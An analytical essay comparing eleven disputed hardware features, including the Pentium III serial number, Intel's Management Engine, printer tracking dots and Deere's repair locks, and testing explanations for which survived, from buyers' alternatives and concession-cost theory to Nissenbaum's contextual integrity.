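Intel let Pentium III owners switch off the serial number, yet dropped the number about 15 months after announcing it. The Management Engine (ME) is still in Intel's processors, although ordinary buyers have never had an official way to switch it off. So whether a feature lasts must depend on more than an off switch. The table, which simplifies a good deal, compares these two features with nine others. In it, "none specific" means that only general laws apply, such as those on privacy and hacking.

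| Feature | Who benefits | Who can use it | Default state | Owner's switch | Disclosed or discovered | Buyers' alternatives | Legal limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III number | Online shops, software companies, managers of company PCs | Any program on the PC | On in most PCs | Yes, but unreliable | Announced | Few, as Intel made about 85% of processors | None specific | Withdrawn |
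| Clipper chip | Investigators, and users who wanted strong encryption | Investigators | On | None | Announced, with a secret algorithm | Many | Court order | Withdrawn |
| IMEI | Networks, police, theft victims | Networks, and some apps until 2019 | On | None | Disclosed | No mobile phone without one | Some countries forbid changing it | Accepted by networks; owners have no choice |
| Printer dots | Investigators | Anyone who can decode them | On | None | Discovered | Black-and-white printers | None specific | Tolerated |
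| Management Engine | Administrators, owners, copyright holders | Intel through firmware, administrators through AMT | On | None official for ordinary buyers | Partly documented | Few, as AMD has a similar processor | None specific | Tolerated |
| Palladium | Owners, software and media companies | Programs and services, with the owner's consent | Never shipped | Promised | Announced | Ordinary Windows, Linux, Macs | None specific | Withdrawn before launch |
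| Windows 11's TPM rule | Owners, Microsoft, employers, game companies | Windows, and services that request attestation | Usually on | Often, but some features stop working | Announced | Windows 10, Linux, Macs | None specific | Tolerated, with longer Windows 10 support |
| Pluton | Windows users, Microsoft | Windows, and Microsoft through firmware | Off on early ThinkPads, on in Copilot+ PCs | Depends on the model | Announced | PCs without it, though fewer each year | None specific | Tolerated |
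| Phone kill switches | Owners | The owner, through the maker's server | On, or offered at set-up | Yes, with the password | Announced | Few | California restricts official use | Accepted |
| Deere's repair locks | Deere and its dealers | Deere and its dealers | On | None | Known mainly through repairs | Other makes, at high cost | State repair laws, and an FTC order awaiting approval | Kept, with wider access to repair tools |
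| Nvidia's mining limit | Gamers, Nvidia | Nvidia | On | None | Announced | Other cards, all scarce | None specific | Withdrawn after Ethereum mining ended |

Nvidia lifted its limit because the mining had stopped, so that case provides little evidence about the effect of protest. The tests below use the other ten cases. Two of the withdrawn features also returned later in some form. Intel gave its server chips a different readable number, and game companies now use attestation, one of the four parts of Palladium.

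### Benefit to the owner

Benefit to the owner only partly explains which features lasted. Phone kill switches mainly help owners and have lasted, while the Clipper chip mainly helped someone else and disappeared. The Pentium III serial number also fits this pattern, because the safer shopping that Intel promised owners was doubtful. But printer dots and Deere's repair locks are still in use, even though the dots do nothing for the printer's owner and the locks make repairs slower and more expensive for farmers. The IMEI, the ME and Palladium are hard to classify because each offers the owner something but is mainly of interest to someone else.

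The benefit people see in a feature seems to be a better explanation of whether they like it than of whether it survives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2019 survey about facial recognition in four countries. Acceptance was 67 per cent in China, 50 per cent in the US, 48 per cent in Britain and 38 per cent in Germany. In all four, people who thought the technology improved security were much more likely to accept it. Perceived benefits, risks and reliability explained acceptance better than age or other personal characteristics. Convenience mattered less, and in Germany it was unrelated to acceptance.

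Anyone can understand how a lock that makes a stolen phone unusable to the thief provides security. Intel also promised in 1999 that its processor serial number would provide security, but cryptographers said publicly that it could not.

Surveys are imperfect evidence of whether people accept a technology. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a study of online age checks, warns that research on acceptance may confuse people's attitude towards a technology with what they do with it. The police had a similar worry about phone locks that owners had to turn on themselves. Surveys also cannot show whether people are right to trust a technology.

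### Owner control

Owners' ability to turn a feature off did not decide whether it survived. In six of the ten cases, a feature with an off switch was withdrawn or one without a switch survived, even if a partial switch counts. Intel and Microsoft offered or promised owners a choice over the Pentium III serial number and Palladium, then dropped both. The IMEI, the printer dots, Intel's Management Engine and Deere's locks survived, although ordinary owners have no official way to turn them off.

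Owner control does not explain why four features survived without any switch. It could explain the Pentium III case, where the switch arguably did not give owners real control because programs could read the serial number during start-up.

Intel thought the default state mattered. Its spokesman Howard High told Computerworld New Zealand that the company would ship the number turned off so that somebody who "wasn't technologically savvy" would not have it on automatically. But most of the PCs arrived with the number on, so the concession did not test whether a number that was off by default would have satisfied people.

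Owners' control over a feature probably affects how comfortable they are with it more than whether it is withdrawn, since a company can keep selling a feature that makes people uncomfortable. A phone lock that the owner could never undo would be much less popular, because a forgotten password or a mistaken command would make the phone permanently unusable.

### Honest disclosure

Features that makers announced seem to have fared worse than features they hid, though one might expect buyers to be more forgiving of the announced ones. Intel announced the Pentium III serial number in advance, as the US government did with the Clipper chip and Microsoft did with Palladium, and all three failed. Printer makers hid their tracking dots, which stayed even after journalists and campaigners exposed them.

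The likely reason is timing. When a company announces a feature, opponents can organise before anyone depends on it. By the time the printer dots became public, investigators already relied on them. The evidence that secrecy benefits manufacturers is poor, because if a company hid a feature, got nervous and quietly removed it, nobody outside would know to put it in the table. Hiding a feature can also be expensive, as HP's Italian fine showed.

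Disclosure may also do little because telling people about something is different from asking their permission. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) measured this difference. The researchers made up 3,840 ways a household device might send out information, such as a fitness tracker sending its owner's exercise routine to a doctor. They asked each participant to rate how acceptable a selection of these were, from −2 to 2, and had 1,731 responses after removing people who failed an attention check.

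| Condition for sending the information | Average rating, depending on who receives it |
|---|---|
| The owner has consented | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The information is stored indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |

Consent was the only condition that made participants' average rating positive for every recipient. When the device's privacy policy permitted the transfer, the average rating was still negative for eight of the nine recipients. Government intelligence agencies were among the least popular recipients, and participants gave negative ratings to sending them information even in an emergency.

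The participants were American online workers, younger and better educated than the country as a whole, and they were judging imaginary devices. Still, the results help explain why announcing the Pentium III serial number did not protect Intel from a backlash. Programs could read the number without the owner's permission.

### Buyers' alternatives

The best-fitting of the four explanations is that a feature fails when buyers can easily choose a product without it and survives otherwise. It fits about seven of the ten cases. Nobody can buy a mobile phone without an IMEI, for example, and someone who avoids Intel because of the ME will find a similar embedded processor in AMD's chips.

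The Clipper chip had several free competitors. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption machines, attributes the chip's failure to free encryption programs such as PGP, Nautilus and PGPfone. It describes them as a response to Clipper, but PGP came out in 1991, two years before the government announced the chip. This strengthens the case that alternatives mattered, because people could already use one when Clipper was announced.

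Buyers' ability to refuse the product did not decide the outcome for the Pentium III, Pluton or Windows 11. Most PC buyers in 1999 had little choice but Intel and kept buying its chips, yet the company dropped the Pentium III's serial number. Buyers in 2022 could easily find a PC without Pluton, but it still spread. Many people refused Windows 11 by staying on Windows 10, which led Microsoft to extend support for Windows 10 but not to change Windows 11's hardware requirement.

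Research on boycotts makes the Pentium III result less surprising. *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, summarises the work of Brayden King, a management professor. He found that a typical boycott has little effect on sales, partly because people buy out of habit and partly because the protesters were often not customers to begin with. The best predictor of success was the amount of media coverage, and the most successful boycotts usually targeted a single well-known company.

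King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and distinguished damage to a company's share price from damage to its image through media coverage. Large companies were more exposed to both. A good reputation protected the share price at first but attracted more coverage. Intel in 1999 closely fits this description, because it was large and famous, its shares held up, and campaigners attacked its brand. Several companies made printers that put yellow tracking dots on pages, but none was as convenient a target as Intel.

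Even so, most boycotts fail. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that large American companies gave in to about 22 per cent of 210 boycotts. King cites earlier estimates that companies gave in to at least a quarter of prominent ones. The failure of the calls to avoid the ME therefore needs no special explanation.

Whether shoppers join a boycott can depend on how easily they can replace the product. In July 2020 the head of Goya, a maker of Latin American food, praised President Trump, which set off both a boycott and a campaign to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* used household purchase records to show that Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent, even though critical posts and news stories outnumbered supportive ones. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Goya's regular Latino customers hardly boycotted, possibly because of loyalty and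 the trouble of switching. Jura Liaukonyte, one of the researchers, told MPR News in *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the boycott worked best on products with close substitutes, such as beans, and had less effect on Goya's adobo seasoning, which is harder to replace.

Bud Light's sales fell by 28 per cent over three months after a promotion with a transgender influencer in April 2023, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024). Bud Light had many close substitutes, which the paper lists among the things that make a brand vulnerable, along with whether other people can see someone using the product.

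Campaigns against hardware features are at a disadvantage because substitution is difficult and participation is hard to see. Someone who objects to one component has to give up the whole computer, whereas a beer drinker can order another beer for about the same price. Friends will also notice the drinker's switch, but they can't see whether a laptop's management processor is running.

The outcome also sometimes depended on the alternatives available to companies rather than to the person buying the computer. Consumers had few ways to refuse the Pentium III number, but it was useless unless banks, shops and software companies adopted it. Those companies already had passwords, cookies and licence keys, so they could ignore it. Palladium likewise needed software makers to rewrite their programs.

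### The cost of giving way

The four explanations all concern the buyer, but the seller's costs explain several of the remaining differences. The political scientist Joseph Luders developed a theory of these costs while studying the American civil rights movement. *Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Turner and De Fazio, describes how the target of a protest compares the losses the protest causes (disruption costs) with what it would lose by agreeing to the demands (concession costs). Each can be low or high, so the theory predicts four responses. The table applies the theory to hardware cases, which Luders did not study.

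| | Giving way costs little | Giving way costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Protest costs little** | Follow local custom: Lenovo ships early Pluton laptops with it off | Resist: Intel keeps the ME, printer makers keep the dots |
| **Protest costs a lot** | Give in: Intel drops the Pentium III number | Waver between small concessions and resistance: Deere on repairs, the US government on key escrow |

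Intel is the most useful example because it faced disputes over both the processor serial number and the Management Engine (ME). In both, it was the largest maker of PC processors, had the same famous brand, and drew objections to a component that people had not asked for. The serial number was easy to remove because almost nobody used it, while removing the ME would have been far harder because PCs need it to start. When Intel confirmed in May 2000 that it would drop the serial number, The Register guessed that the circuitry was already in the next processor and would return zeros. Intel had posted a white paper praising the number only ten days earlier, so it could evidently change its mind late without much trouble.

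The concession was a small sacrifice for Intel. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, reported that Intel also left out hardware support for digital certificates, which banks would have liked. According to his anonymous Intel source, a management committee decided after hearing from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the features. The source said Intel weighed the gains against the bad publicity, which is almost exactly the comparison Luders describes, though the account comes from one unnamed person.

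Luders also treats a movement as a bundle of separate demands, each with its own costs. *Patterns of Regional Change* (Luders, 2012) gives the example of school desegregation in Atlanta and New Orleans, where very different struggles both produced only token changes. Companies facing hardware protests also tend to grant the cheapest demand first. Intel changed a default setting within hours but took more than a year to give up the serial number. Deere agreed to share its repair software but kept parts pairing. Microsoft extended free updates for Windows 10 but kept the TPM requirement.

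Removing a feature usually gets harder over time, as it did with the ME. A protest of the same size would probably have achieved more in 2006 than in 2017, but hardly anyone in 2006 knew of a reason to protest.

A protest can also affect a company's later designs. Kellogg Insight describes research by King and two colleagues, who found that companies under pressure often create social responsibility committees and reports. These bring in staff who sympathise with the activists and stay after the campaign ends. Something like this may have happened at Intel, where an engineer said the company's later server number had a lock because of the 1999 protests.

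The theory does not always work. Turner and De Fazio tested it on Northern Ireland in 1968, where William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced heavy pressure from both civil rights marchers and their loyalist opponents. Under the theory he should have wavered, but he resisted throughout, even after losing his post. They conclude that ideology and emotion also affect such decisions. A manager who believes that an off switch would weaken security may refuse one even if it would be cheap to provide.

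### Information in the wrong place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers an explanation for why some features that reveal information anger people while others hardly bother them. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, she argues that privacy means information moves in ways that suit the setting, not that it stays secret. Patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, and nobody thinks they have lost their privacy by doing so.

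In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every movement of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, such as consent, a warrant, confidentiality or a legal duty. A new technology that changes any of the five may break a norm, even when the information is the same. Her example is a video camera in a public place. Passers-by could always see each other, but a person on camera cannot see who is watching.

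When a company's IT department reads the Pentium III serial numbers of its own PCs, the sender, the recipient and the purpose all suit a workplace. When a website reads the number from a home PC, the recipient is a stranger, and the owner may not know it is happening. The website therefore gets the number on different terms, which is why Intel's comparison with a driver's licence fails. An IMEI normally goes to a phone company that the owner already deals with, so sending it does not break norms in this way.

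Nissenbaum's account also explains why an off switch may not settle an argument. In her view, consent is only one possible set of terms for sharing information, and asking for it does not make every use appropriate. The boycotters feared websites that would refuse visitors who withheld their numbers. Such websites would have had consent from everyone they served, but many people would still have thought they had no right to ask for the number.

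She thinks a new practice that breaks an existing norm may be justified if it serves people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Tracing a stolen processor by its number might pass this test.

Nissenbaum's theory has a gap that matters for serial numbers. She warns that privacy norms can fail to cover raw data, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, because they seem meaningless until somebody analyses them. A 96-bit serial number likewise reveals nothing about its owner until companies use it to match their records.

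The sharpest criticism of contextual integrity is that it can justify almost anything. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that judges who applied the theory would tend to favour companies, which can afford to argue at length about what a setting is like and what it is for. He also cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubted that different analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. For example, the Pentium III's serial number broke a norm if an online shop in 1999 was like a street market, where customers are anonymous, but not if it was like a bank, where asking for identification is normal. Someone who already knows that people were angry can choose the comparison that explains their anger.

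The theory is also about information, so it explains little about objections to features that stop a machine from working. A farmer who cannot start a tractor, for example, may have no complaint about privacy.

### What eleven cases can establish

These cases are well known because people noticed the features and argued about them. Intel's server number, by contrast, attracted almost no attention. Many other features may have gone similarly unnoticed, and companies must have abandoned some before announcing them. A sample that leaves out both groups probably makes protest look more important than it was.

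Several possible causes also occur together. The ME has no official off switch, has few alternatives and is hard to remove, so its survival cannot show which of these mattered. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) addressed this problem in campaigns against companies with qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of causes instead of testing them one at a time. It found that the effect of activism depended heavily on context. The method needs enough cases to cover the combinations. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them.

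The cases are also not independent. Intel designed the identification number in its server processors with the Pentium III protests in mind, and Windows 11 requires a later version of the security chip that alarmed critics of Palladium. Most of the disputes took place in the United States, and the same features might have been received differently elsewhere, since the facial recognition survey found large differences between countries.

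Even a small sample can disprove a rule, because one exception is enough. The comparison shows that an off switch is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to survive, that a company may give in to a boycott without losing sales, and that a secret feature can survive being exposed.

These cases only suggest that the cost of removing a feature usually decided the outcome, and that protests work best before other things depend on the feature. Luders's chapter summary describes case studies as "less useful" for finding out how reliably costs predict responses. It is also too easy to assume that a feature survived because removing it would have been costly. For example, a firmware change could presumably stop a printer from adding tracking dots, and the supposed cost lies in the makers' private dealings with the Secret Service.

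A fair test would estimate the costs from a company's own records before looking at the outcome. Turner and De Fazio could read cabinet minutes and private letters, but the Pentium III case has only one anonymous source, and Intel has not published its discussions about the ME.
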